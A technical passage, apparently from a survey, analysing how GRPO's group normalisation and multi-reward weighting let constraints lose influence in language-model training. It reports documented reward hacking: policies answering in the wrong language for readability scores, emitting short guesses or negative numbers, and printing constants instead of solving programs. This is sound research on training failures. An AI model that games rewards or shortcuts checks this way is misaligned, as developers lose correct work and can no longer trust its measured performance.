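Removing the standard deviation makes the size of an update depend on the size of the reward gap again. Within the same batch, a group with rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 produces one hundredth of the update of a group with rewards of 1 and 0. But if the gaps are equally small in every group, AdamW scales the updates back up. A penalty shared by the whole group still cancels, the constraint still has no influence in a group where every response complies, and the compliant response at 0.4 still has a negative advantage.

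Dropping the division by the standard deviation also has a drawback, because the division strengthens the response to rare compliance as well as to rare exploits. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping it shrinks the advantage almost threefold for groups of 8, and up to tenfold for groups of 64 to 128. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable number that set its chance of success. After 150 steps with groups of 8, GRPO had raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 99%, while Dr. GRPO had reached 88%. Step size may explain some of this difference, since each update is at most half as large without the division. The simulation also didn't involve a language model. Still, if "success" means following a rule that the policy almost always breaks, dropping the division could slow the policy's recovery.

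### Larger groups

A larger group is more likely to contain both violations and compliant responses. If the policy complies 1% of the time, 8% of groups of eight include at least one compliant response, compared with 47% of groups of 64. If it complies 0.1% of the time, only 6% of groups of 64 include one.

Bay and Yearick calculated how often all the responses in a group would get the same mark, making the group uninformative. They used Llama-3.1-8B's success rates over 64 attempts at each problem in Big-Math, a set of about 216,000 maths problems. The share of uninformative groups would be 44% with groups of eight and 17% with groups of 64. Larger groups can't reduce it much further, because the model solved 11% of the problems either every time or never.

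They also calculated how large a group must be for the average update to reach 95% of the value it approaches as groups grow very large. A problem that the policy solves half the time needs 11 responses, while one it solves 5% of the time needs 69. A uniform group size therefore gives too many responses to prompts the policy solves about half the time and too few to those where a success, or a compliant response, is rare.

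But larger groups also amplify rare exploits. The only exploit among 64 responses gets an advantage of +7.94, compared with +2.65 among 8. If a group almost never contains two instances of an exploit, increasing the group size from 8 to 64 triples the average push towards it. Larger groups therefore help most when the reward already ranks compliance above violation.

The average success rate is a poor guide to how large a group needs to be. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that it underestimates how often groups are uniform, because prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose the policy solves half the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The average of 50% suggests that 12.5% of groups of four will be uniform, but the true figure is about 66%. In their training runs on grade-school maths problems, 69% of groups were uniform.

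Their remedy is to compare each response with a fixed standard, so that a correct answer always gets +1 and a wrong one −1. With groups of four, this reached 73.8% accuracy, against 28.4% for a method based on the group mean. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the 7-billion-parameter model in *DeepSeekMath* scored 88.2% on the same test in 2024 after ordinary GRPO with groups of 64. Something besides uniform groups may therefore have gone wrong in the weaker runs. If the scorer marked every violation as wrong, a fixed standard would at least lower the probability of every response in a group made up only of violations. But the lost probability could go to other violations, as with likelihood displacement in DPO.

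Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO), a variant of GRPO published in 2025, discards uniform groups and samples new ones to avoid wasted updates. *Reasoning Curriculum* states the condition for keeping a group only in terms of whether answers are correct. Under that condition, a group of eight responses passes the filter if four solve the task, even if all eight break a rule.

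### MDP-GRPO and prompts with many constraints

Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, address prompts on which fully compliant responses are rare. Their training set contains 3,000 prompts with one to six added requirements, such as a forbidden word, a maximum length or an exact closing phrase. A program checks each requirement, and the reward is the fraction that the response meets. They change GRPO in four ways:

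- The policy samples each response in a group at a different temperature, the setting that controls randomness. This makes it less likely that all the responses earn the same reward.
- Each response gets a second advantage, measured from a fixed anchor. For a prompt with C constraints and a reward of r, it is 2√C × (r − 0.5), so it is positive when the response meets more than half of the constraints. It makes up 20% of the final advantage.
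- A shaping function limits both advantages and gives low scores more weight than high ones. An advantage of +2.65 becomes +1.21, and −2.65 becomes −1.94.
- The KL penalty is optionally stronger for responses with a negative advantage.

The anchor restores a signal in uniform groups, but that signal can favour violations. Suppose a prompt has four constraints, one of them a ban, and all eight responses break the ban while meeting the other three. GRPO alone leaves the policy unchanged, but the anchor gives each response +1, or about +0.17 after shaping and weighting, so training reinforces all eight. Shaping doesn't fix an inadequate penalty either, because it puts extra weight on whichever responses score low, which in the earlier example is the compliant one.

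Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues trained two small models with groups of eight responses and tested them on 500 new prompts. The table shows how often a response met every constraint.

| Training | Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 20.8% |
| GRPO | 29.0% | 24.8% |
| GRPO with the anchor | 32.6% | 24.9% |
| GRPO with the anchor and shaping | 33.4% | 25.4% |
| MDP-GRPO with varied temperatures | 32.8% | 25.2% |

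With 500 prompts, each figure has a sampling error of about two percentage points, so the improvement over GRPO is suggestive for Gemma and negligible for Llama. On IFEval, an established test of instruction-following, the anchor alone helped Llama more, raising its rate from 58.5% to 62.5%. Scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed.

Adding the anchor and shaping to GRPO helped more on prompts with more constraints. The untrained model met every constraint on fewer than 10% of prompts with four constraints. On prompts with five, the model trained with GRPO alone met them all about 12% of the time, and the model trained with the anchor and shaping as well did so about 20% of the time. This is to be expected if uniform groups are the problem, since fully compliant responses are rarest on the hardest prompts. But if about 100 of the test prompts had five constraints, the sampling error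 on the difference between 12% and 20% would be around five points, so the difference could be partly luck.

Varied temperatures helped more with small groups. With groups of four, they raised Gemma's rate from 28.6% to 30.6%. This is slightly above GRPO's rate with groups of eight, although this difference is also within the sampling error. With groups of eight, adding varied temperatures to the anchor and shaping didn't help.

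Even the best of these policies broke at least one constraint on two thirds of the test prompts. The reward gives partial credit, so a response that meets four of five constraints earns 0.8, whether the one it breaks is a formatting preference or an absolute ban.

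## How a constraint's weight is lost when reward terms are added and normalised

GRPO needs a single reward for each response, but developers usually want several things, such as a correct answer in the right format with no forbidden content. They commonly score each requirement separately, multiply the scores by weights, add them up, and compute the group-relative advantage from the total. The weights are meant to reflect how much each requirement matters, but normalising the total changes their effect, so a constraint with a large weight can end up with little influence on training.

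### When one term varies more than another

Suppose a driving model proposes four routes. Each earns up to 10 points for progress and 1 point for staying in the drivable area, and the designer gives both terms a weight of 1.

| Route | Progress | Compliance | Total | Advantage: add, then normalise | Advantage: normalise each, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, compliant | 7 | 1 | 8 | +1.21 | +2 |
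| Fast, violating | 7 | 0 | 7 | +0.73 | 0 |
| Slow, compliant | 3 | 1 | 4 | −0.73 | 0 |
| Slow, violating | 3 | 0 | 3 | −1.21 | −2 |

The common recipe reinforces the fast route that breaks the rule and discourages the slow one that obeys it. In this group, progress has a standard deviation of 2 and compliance 0.5, so progress has four times the influence despite equal weights. The last column normalises each term by its own mean and standard deviation before adding them, which makes the two routes tie.

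In one sense the result is what the designer specified, because a violation cancelled only one point of progress and the fast route gained four. A weight of 4 on compliance would have produced the tie without any change to the arithmetic. But to choose that weight, the designer has to know how much each term will vary, which depends on the prompt and changes as the policy learns. If the terms come from different reward models, their scales are often arbitrary.

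*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for very large groups and uncorrelated reward terms, the correlation between a term and the advantage is the term's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. For two terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The paper's method, also called MO-GRPO, normalises each term before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71. Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, but this leaves the correlations at 0.20 and 0.98, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change a correlation. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes the same effect and includes an ablation on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which kept the size of the advantages equal and changed only the order of adding and normalising.

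Ichihara and colleagues tested MO-GRPO on translation from English into easily readable Japanese or Chinese. One reward, BLEURT, compares the translation with a reference translation, and the other measures readability. On the Chinese test texts, the readability scores of Llama-3.2-3B varied more than ten times as much as its BLEURT scores. The table shows the results of training that model, first with the two rewards alone and then with a large penalty added for answering in another language. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, compared the trained model's translations with the untrained model's.

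| Training | Not in Chinese | Not in Chinese, with penalty | Judge's win rate | Judge's win rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 14.7% | 50% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 1.2% | 28.3% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% | 71.7% | 74.0% |

The GRPO policy had learned to write in other languages, because that text could score as easy to read. Similarly, a policy in the Japanese runs answered in plain English and got a readability score of 0.99.

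This is a clear case of reward gaming, but normalisation explains only part of it. No reward term required the answer to be in Chinese, and BLEURT measured this only indirectly. Once the researchers added that requirement, the policies trained with all three methods mostly met it. The problem also varied with the model. On Japanese, GRPO improved the readability of Qwen2.5-7B's translations without lowering their BLEURT score.

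The remedy doesn't have to work group by group. When Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, before training, and kept them fixed, the policy didn't game the readability score either. Putting the rewards on sensible scales seems to be what matters, although fixed estimates can become inaccurate when the kind of text changes.

### Different responses with the same advantage

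*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a related loss of information. Suppose a group has two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, one for solving the task and one for obeying a rule. The first response fails at both, so its total is 0. The second solves the task, so its total is 1 if it breaks the rule and 2 if it obeys. The advantages are −1 and +1 in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. (The paper gives ±0.71 because it uses the sample standard deviation, which is larger in small groups.) The policy therefore gets the same push towards the second response whether or not that response obeys the rule.

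GDPO normalises each reward within the group, adds the results, and then normalises the sum over the whole batch. The second response now gets +1 if it only solves the task and +2 if it also meets the constraint. The batch step rescales both scores equally, so a response that does both still gets twice as much.

One example in Liu and colleagues' paper doesn't work. Three responses have rewards of 1, 1 and 0 on one criterion and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO learns nothing from them. The paper says GDPO would produce non-zero advantages here. It does for each criterion separately, but the two sets are exact opposites and cancel when added with equal weights. The paper also counts the distinct advantage values each method can produce. GDPO produces far more than GRPO, which means it distinguishes responses more finely, but the count doesn't measure whether it ranks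 them correctly.

In the first experiment, small Qwen2.5 models learned to call software tools. They received a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The table shows averages over five runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
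| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GDPO's advantage over GRPO is modest, and with 3 billion parameters the gain in correct format shrinks to 0.6 percentage points. The zero for correct format without division by the standard deviation is more striking. Liu and colleagues attribute it to unstable training, but the scales of the rewards suggest a more specific explanation. When all four responses in a group are equally correct, only the format reward varies, and dividing by the standard deviation gives it full weight. Without the division, the format reward stays small next to the correctness reward, which has six times its range.

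In the second experiment, the models solved competition maths problems and earned a separate reward for staying under 4,000 tokens. Both rewards were 0 or 1, so a difference in range can't explain the results. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 29.4% accuracy with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and 6.5% of its answers were over the limit with GDPO, compared with 10.8% with GRPO. All three models exceeded the limit less often with GDPO on every test. Accuracy was also higher with GDPO in ten of the fifteen comparisons, equal in one and slightly lower in four. When models were trained to write code with three rewards, the two methods had similar pass rates, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and fewer of its answers exceeded the limit.

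### The shared denominator

With fixed weights, a designer can compensate for a term's scale by trial and error. This is harder when a Lagrange multiplier sets the weight, because the multiplier has to produce a predictable response. Girgis and colleagues study what happens to multipliers in GRPO.

Let R be the task reward and C an indicator cost, with weights λ_R and λ_C that add up to one. The common recipe forms S = λ_R R − λ_C C, subtracts the group mean, and divides by the standard deviation of S, written σ_S. Now write Z_R and Z_C for the reward and the cost after normalising each on its own. Since R minus its mean equals σ_R Z_R, and likewise for C, the advantage is

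(λ_R σ_R / σ_S) × Z_R − (λ_C σ_C / σ_S) × Z_C

A term's effective weight is therefore its set weight multiplied by its standard deviation and divided by the standard deviation of the sum. In the four-route example, both set weights are 1, but the effective weights are 0.97 for progress and 0.24 for compliance.

The denominator σ_S contains every weight, so raising one multiplier also changes the effective weight of every other term. Girgis and colleagues derive the size of this effect and conclude that it changes the balance between the reward and the other constraints. That can't be right within a single group, because the same number divides every term and leaves the ratio between any two of the others unchanged. But each group has its own denominator, so a multiplier also changes how much one group counts relative to another, and a constraint can lose most of its influence this way.

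Suppose violations have been frequent, and the multiplier has pushed the weights to 0.05 for the reward and 0.95 for the constraint. In a group where every response complies, only 0.05 × R varies. Normalisation divides by its standard deviation, 0.05 × σ_R, so the 0.05 cancels and the reward acts at full strength, as if the constraint had no weight.

If 95 groups in 100 are like this and the other five contain both compliant and violating responses, then in the 95 groups the reward has an effective weight of 1, while in the other five the constraint has an effective weight of about 1. Raising the multiplier to 0.999 would change almost nothing.

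The fix is to normalise each term first and apply the weights afterwards:

A = λ_R Z_R − λ_C Z_C

The reward now has a weight of 0.05 in all 100 groups, for a total of 5, and the constraint has a weight of 0.95 in five groups, for a total of 4.75. The multiplier has made the two totals nearly equal, and a larger multiplier could make the constraint's total exceed the reward's. Girgis and colleagues call this method Constrained GRPO and acknowledge that it no longer optimises the original Lagrangian exactly, because each term is now in units of its own spread.

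### Too much enforcement in a gridworld

In the gridworld experiment, the agent earned a reward for reaching a goal and incurred costs for stepping on lava or letting its battery run below 10%. Each violation had a threshold of 1%. Girgis and colleagues trained five agents with each recipe.

Adding the reward terms before normalising them enforced the constraints too strongly. Both violation rates dropped almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small, and the agents learned less reliably. When each term was normalised first, the violation rates rose towards 1%, which left the agents freer to reach the goal. With fixed weights, a weight of just 0.01 on lava made the agents avoid it almost completely when the terms were added first, while normalising each term first allowed the weight to control their behaviour gradually.

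The same cancellation probably explains this result. Early in training, few agents reach the goal, so in many groups all eight episodes earn no reward. Only the costs vary, and the division scales them to full strength whatever their weight. A developer who wants a ban might welcome this outcome, but it arose because only the costs happened to vary, rather than because the designer prioritised them.

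### Too little enforcement on the road

In the driving experiment, the other reward terms outweighed the constraint. Girgis and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to plan four seconds of driving, first on recorded trajectories and then with reinforcement learning on about 11,000 further scenes. They tested it on Navhard, a set of difficult scenes from the NAVSIM-v2 benchmark. Stage 1 has 450 real scenes, and stage 2 has 5,462 synthetic ones, many of which start from a bad position or heading.

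The benchmark's composite score multiplies four pass-or-fail checks by a weighted average of softer criteria. A route that causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or runs a red light scores zero, unless the human driver committed the same violation. The softer criteria include progress, comfort and the time gap to other vehicles.

The reward in the simplest GRPO run was the sum of four terms, each weighted 0.25: collision avoidance, drivable-area compliance, driving direction and the average of the softer criteria. The table gives the stage 1 results, with the stage 2 composite in the last column.

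| Training | Progress | Drivable area | No collision | Composite | Composite, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.836 | 0.789 | 0.953 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, equal weights, summed first | 0.968 | 0.625 | 0.891 | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| GRPO, equal weights, normalised first | 0.954 | 0.661 | 0.908 | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| GRPO, tuned weights, summed first | 0.967 | 0.643 | 0.887 | 0.463 | 0.350 |
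| GRPO, tuned weights, normalised first | 0.890 | 0.765 | 0.932 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing reward | 0.944 | 0.800 | 0.897 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| PPO, all-or-nothing reward | 0.862 | 0.731 | 0.944 | 0.589 | 0.415 |
| PPO with multipliers | 0.721 | 0.891 | 0.986 | 0.737 | 0.536 |
| Constrained GRPO, summed first | 0.868 | 0.887 | 0.955 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised first | 0.796 | 0.928 | 0.957 | 0.774 | 0.516 |

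Equal-weight GRPO raised the model's progress score from 0.836 to 0.968, but it also increased the share of scenes in which the model left the drivable area from 21.1% to 37.5%. The composite score fell by almost a third.

The summed reward alone gives the policy no reason to drive this way. Leaving the drivable area loses 0.25, while going from no progress to full progress adds only 0.08, because progress makes up 5/16 of the softer criteria. But if all 16 routes for a scene comply and differ only in progress, with a standard deviation of 0.05, their total rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.004. In a group where half the routes leave the drivable area and nothing else differs, the standard deviation of the totals is 0.125. Dividing by the group's standard deviation scales both up to 1, so a point of reward counts 32 times as much in the compliant group. Training on many such scenes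 rewards driving further and faster.

The runs with tuned weights support this explanation, because summing the reward terms before normalising them largely cancelled the weights. Girgis and colleagues chose the weights after seeing where the supervised model was weak, setting 0.8 for the drivable area and 0.05 for the softer criteria. Tuning raised drivable-area compliance only from 0.625 to 0.643 when the terms were summed first, but from 0.661 to 0.765 when each term was normalised first.

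It is less clear whether equal-weight GRPO produced a reward-gamed policy. On the test scenes, the fall in the three compliance terms lowers the training reward by 0.082, while the extra progress raises it by 0.010. To make up the difference, the softer criteria missing from the table would have to improve by half their full range, which is implausible for a model that collides more often. The reward may have risen on the training scenes, but it almost certainly fell on the test scenes, along with the composite. The policy gained progress at the expense of its total reward because GRPO optimises a reweighted average, in which scenes with small reward differences count as much as scenes with large ones.

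### Why the all-or-nothing reward did poorly

Training on the composite itself prevents progress from outweighing a violation, because any violation scores zero. GRPO with this reward still scored 0.612, below the supervised model's 0.651.

Girgis and colleagues attribute the problem to multiplying the reward terms. If all 16 routes for a scene leave the drivable area, every one scores zero, and the policy learns nothing from them. If half of these routes also hit another car, a sum would favour the half that didn't, but the product gives a small breach and a crash the same score of zero. The policy is therefore most likely to learn nothing from the scenes where it most needs correction.

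In scenes where all routes comply, normalisation still scales the softer criteria up to full strength, as it does with the sum. This fits the results, in which progress rose to 0.944, drivable-area compliance barely changed, and collisions became more common. But group normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because PPO, which uses a learned critic and doesn't compare responses within a group, did even worse with the same reward on stage 1.

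### How much the order matters

Constrained GRPO used the softer criteria as the reward and required each of three checks to pass in 99% of scenes, leaving out red lights because the model almost never ran them. It reached the highest stage 1 composite score, 0.774. Normalising the reward terms before summing them also changed how the multipliers behaved. When Girgis and colleagues summed first, the drivable-area multiplier rose almost to its maximum of 1, but compliance stayed below the target during training and progress kept rising. When they normalised first, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps, and progress fell as its weight fell. Collisions later increased, and the weight shifted to the collision constraint.

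Replacing the tuned weights with multipliers, however, affected the final score more than the order of operations did. It raised the stage 1 composite by 0.28 when the terms were summed first and by 0.15 when they were normalised first. With multipliers, normalising first raised the stage 1 composite from 0.743 to 0.774. This difference is only suggestive, because with 450 scenes each figure has a sampling error of about 0.02. The stage 2 gain, from 0.436 to 0.516, is firmer. PPO with multipliers reached 0.737 on stage 1 and had the highest stage 2 score of the trained models, 0.536, although it made the least progress. A method without group normalisation can therefore do about as well, but it requires training a critic.

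None of these policies treats the drivable area as a hard constraint. Even the best policy left the drivable area in 7% of the stage 1 scenes, seven times the 1% limit.

The order had a larger effect on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Here the reward favoured short answers, and the constraints required correct answers, the right format and a whole-number result. The table shows the share of correct answers for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

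| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| Constrained GRPO, summed first | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised first | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% |
| PPO with multipliers | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% |

At 7 billion parameters, summing the rewards before normalising them lowered accuracy by almost 16 percentage points and cut the average answer from 257 tokens to 120. Normalisation would produce this pattern if it cancelled the weights. The largest model solves most problems, so in many groups every answer is correct and only the brevity reward differs between answers. Normalising then gives that reward full strength, however small its weight is.

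GDPO also normalises each term before adding them, but it has no multipliers, and its 7B model's answers were nearly as short as those of the summed recipe. Normalising first keeps the weights meaningful, but a person or an algorithm still has to choose them. Constrained GRPO, which uses multipliers, met its correctness targets of 75%, 90% and 95% in training but fell 4 to 10 points short on new problems in the test.

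### What normalising each term leaves unsolved

Normalising each reward term separately removes differences in scale between terms, including those the designer intended. Multiplying a penalty by 1,000 before normalisation therefore has no effect, and the designer has to change the weight applied afterwards instead. Normalising also magnifies trivial differences within each term, as GRPO already does with a single reward.

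For a yes-or-no rule, normalising the cost also usefully increases the penalty for a violation as violations become rarer. The difference in normalised cost between a violating and a compliant response is 2 when half the group violates the rule, about 3 when one response in eight does, and about 8 when one in 64 does. If every response violates the rule, the penalty is still zero, as under ordinary GRPO.

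A policy can also still offset a violation by scoring higher on other rewards. In the four-route example, the fast, violating route tied with the slow, compliant one and would have won with slightly more weight on progress. Ichihara and colleagues note that their equal weights are a problem when one objective is safety and another is style. In an experiment in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, MO-GRPO still drifted towards the reward that was easier to earn.

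Normalising reward terms before adding them now takes a single setting in TRL, a widely used training library, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows. Later papers mostly adjust how the normalised terms combine. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) adds a factor to GDPO that changes each term's weight according to how far the policy has mastered it. *CorrGRPO* (2026) uses the correlations between terms and can run on top of GDPO, though the combination does not always outperform GDPO alone. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that all such methods still merge the rewards before updating the policy, so conflicting terms interfere with one another.

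*GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses that interference by discarding responses whose reward terms conflict. The strict version discards any response with a positive advantage on one term and a negative advantage on another, so that the response has no effect on the policy. A milder version discards a response only if its terms largely cancel. Prompts that lose many responses also count for less in training. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the strict version raised average scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness, as measured by the same reward models used to train it.

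The strict version of this filter ignores a response that solves the task by breaking a hard constraint, because the response has a positive task advantage and a negative constraint advantage. As a result, training no longer reinforces the response but doesn't discourage it either.

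## Why the reward that is easier to earn takes over

One reward can be easier to earn than another even when both are on the same scale. For example, a language model can always write a short answer, but it can only sometimes solve the problem. Li and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, GRPO training on the sum of two such rewards ends up optimising only the easier one. Most of their training runs on language models ended the same way.

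### Two rewards and three actions

The simplified model has one prompt and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. The primary reward stands for what the developer mainly wants, such as a correct answer, and the auxiliary reward for something extra, such as brevity. The policy picks one of three actions.

| Action | Chance of the primary reward | Chance of the auxiliary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Null | 0 | 0 |
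| Auxiliary | η | 1 |
| Primary | η + (1 − η)ρ | η |

The compatibility, η, is the chance that a response earns both rewards. The primary success rate, ρ, is the chance that the primary action earns the primary reward when it doesn't earn both.

In the paper's main example, η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9. The primary action earns the primary reward 91% of the time, while the auxiliary action earns it only 10% of the time. But the auxiliary action earns more in total, averaging 1.10 across the two rewards compared with 1.01 for the primary action. The auxiliary action always earns at least one reward, while the primary action earns neither with probability (1 − η)(1 − ρ), or 0.09, which is the difference between the two totals.

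The theorem covers any symmetric rule for combining the two rewards, meaning one whose score stays the same if they are swapped. Earning one reward must also score higher than earning neither, and earning both must score at least as high as earning one. If η and ρ are below 1, GRPO drives the probability of the auxiliary action towards 100% from any starting policy. This holds for any step size and any group of at least two responses, though the proof uses the average update, without sampling noise.

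To prove this, Li and colleagues compare the two actions under the same random draws. Either both actions earn both rewards, or the auxiliary action earns exactly one while the primary action earns one or none. The auxiliary action therefore never scores lower than the primary action. Within a group, raising a response's score never lowers its advantage, so the auxiliary action has the higher average advantage whatever the current policy is.

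### The better action gains, then loses

The auxiliary action may not lead at first, even with a higher average advantage. An update pushes each action in proportion to its probability times its average advantage, so common actions move faster. Li and colleagues start the example with probabilities of 0.5 for the null action, 0.45 for the primary action and only 0.05 for the auxiliary action.

The arithmetic is simplest for a policy gradient that subtracts the average reward and doesn't normalise. The push on each action is then its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.51 for the starting policy. The primary action beats the average by 0.50 and has a probability of 0.45, so its push is about 0.23. The auxiliary action beats the average by 0.59, but its probability is only 0.05, so its push is about 0.03. The primary action therefore gains probability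 at first, mostly from the null action.

Once the null action has almost disappeared, the other two actions can gain probability only from each other. If the policy picks the primary action 90% of the time and the auxiliary action 10%, the average reward is 1.019. The primary action earns 1.01, which is now below average, so its probability falls from then on. With GRPO in groups of eight, the auxiliary action reaches a probability of 99% after 10,235 updates. If the true reward weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the policy's true reward first rises and then falls towards 0.19, although the primary action would earn 0.83.

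The unnormalised policy gradient ends at the same action after 19,637 updates because that action has the higher sum of rewards, so group normalisation does not cause this result. If the developer values both rewards equally, the policy has learned the right action. The result is multi-reward hacking only if the true reward ranks the primary action higher. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, this happens when ρ is above 1/9.

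The theorem also puts no limit on how many updates a takeover can require. With η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, one starting policy needs about a million updates before the auxiliary action reaches 99%. Whether a takeover happens within a normal training run has to be tested by experiment.

### Short guesses and negative answers

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on hard maths problems for 500 steps, with a limit of 512 tokens per answer. The primary reward was 1 for a correct final answer. They tested two auxiliary rewards separately:

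- The brevity reward was 1 for any answer under 200 tokens. Some correct solutions are that short, so the two rewards are compatible.
- The negative-answer reward was 1 for any final answer below zero. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution, so the rewards are almost incompatible. The idea comes from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), which trained models against a verifier that accepted either the correct answer or any negative number.

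The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@4, the share of new problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts. Trust-anchored gating, the paper's method, gives the auxiliary reward only when the answer is correct.

| Training | pass@4, brevity | Average tokens, brevity | pass@4, negative | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 497 | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% | 3.9% |
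| Sum | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% | 100% |
| Sum, with Dr. GRPO | 21.2% | 9 | 3.9% | 100% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% | 4.1% |
| Minimum of the two rewards | 21.9% | 9 | 5.1% | 76.1% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 22.2% | 9 | 4.0% | 91.9% |
| MO-GRPO | 21.7% | 9 | 2.1% | 100% |
| Trust-anchored gating | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% | 4.1% |

With the brevity reward, the policy trained on the sum wrote nine-token answers that contained only a guess in the required format. Its accuracy was 20.7% with one attempt and barely a percentage point higher with four, so it evidently made much the same guess each time.

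The 22.0% is still almost three times the untrained model's 7.6%. The untrained model's answers averaged 497 tokens, so most of them probably hit the 512-token limit before reaching a result, whereas a guess fits within it. Correctness improved during training but ended far below what training on correctness alone achieved. This counts as multi-reward hacking under the paper's definition, which compares the policy with the best alternative, but not under the narrower test of whether training made the model worse. The negative-answer run counts as hacking under both, because its pass@4 fell below its starting value.

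Low starting accuracy can also hide the fact that the easier reward has taken over. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on the same hard problems, using the sum of the correctness and brevity rewards. Its answers were only about eight tokens long, but it still reached 17.2% accuracy, compared with 20.1% when trained on correctness alone. A developer watching only accuracy would hardly have noticed that the model had stopped reasoning.

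The negative-answer result also appeared in larger models and in the Llama family, sometimes only late in training. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the sum kept pace with correctness-only training for most of the run, then fell to 4.4% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for correctness alone. The brevity reward did less damage on Llama-3.1-8B. When trained on the sum, that model kept almost all its answers within a 128-token limit, but it fitted its reasoning into that space and its accuracy stayed between 55% and 62%. Correctness alone gave 76.6% and trust-anchored gating gave 62.7%, so gating had little or no advantage over the sum on that model.

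### Programs that exit at once

In the programming experiments, the primary reward required a program to pass every test. One auxiliary reward went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs do. The other required under 3 milliseconds, and no correct program in the experiment ran that fast. The table gives pass@4 on 185 new problems.

| Training | 60 ms, 1.7B | 60 ms, 4B | 3 ms, 1.7B | 3 ms, 4B |
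|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 45.9% | 17.6% | 45.9% |
| Correctness only | 32.5% | 59.3% | 32.5% | 59.3% |
| Sum | 9.6% | 35.0% | 0.0% | 10.8% |
| MO-GRPO | 14.8% | 37.2% | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| Trust-anchored gating | 35.5% | 59.5% | 33.5% | 58.5% |

Both models performed worse after training than before, even with the compatible 60-millisecond reward. In the paper's examples, the policies trained on the sum print a constant without reading the input. These results are harder to attribute to the length limit than the maths results are, because the models had up to 4,096 tokens for each program.

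### Why the usual remedies failed

Under the minimum rule, an answer scores only if it earns both rewards. The theorem doesn't cover this rule, because earning one reward scores no better than earning none. But the rule also gives no score to long correct solutions, which are most of what the policy can produce at first, while a short guess is sometimes right and does score. Under the negative-answer reward, a policy can score only on the 5% of problems with a negative solution. The smaller model stalled at 38.7%, and the larger one learned to answer with negative numbers.

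The Lagrange multiplier enforced a requirement that at least half the answers earn the auxiliary reward. Once they did, the multiplier fell to zero within about twenty steps. Training continued on correctness alone, but the policy didn't recover. By then, its answers to a given problem were probably nearly all right or nearly all wrong, which left GRPO with no advantages to learn from.

This run is weak evidence against multipliers in general, because the constraint protected brevity instead of correctness. Constrained GRPO kept the largest model accurate on grade-school maths when correctness was the constraint, but Li and colleagues didn't test that setup.

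The theorem also does not cover MO-GRPO, the per-term normalisation by Ichihara and colleagues. In the simplified model with ρ = 0.9, MO-GRPO selects the auxiliary action when η is below about 0.18, and above that the result depends on the starting policy. In the Qwen3 maths and programming experiments, it failed every time. When no answer in a group is correct, the correctness term is constant and contributes nothing, but brevity still varies and gets its full weight.

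A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 didn't prevent the takeover either. A coefficient of 1 did, but the models then learned so little that their accuracy stayed close to the untrained level.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a different defence for training on a long list of grading criteria: leaving out a random part of the list for each group. It reports less reward hacking in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues adapted the method by dropping their one auxiliary reward from half the groups. This worked for the 4-billion-parameter model with the negative-answer reward, where accuracy was 48.8%, compared with 50.3% when training on correctness alone. It failed for the smaller model with that reward, and for both models with the brevity reward. With only one auxiliary reward, dropout halves how often the shortcut is rewarded but doesn't change the size of the reward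 in the remaining groups.

### How a small weight disappears on hard prompts

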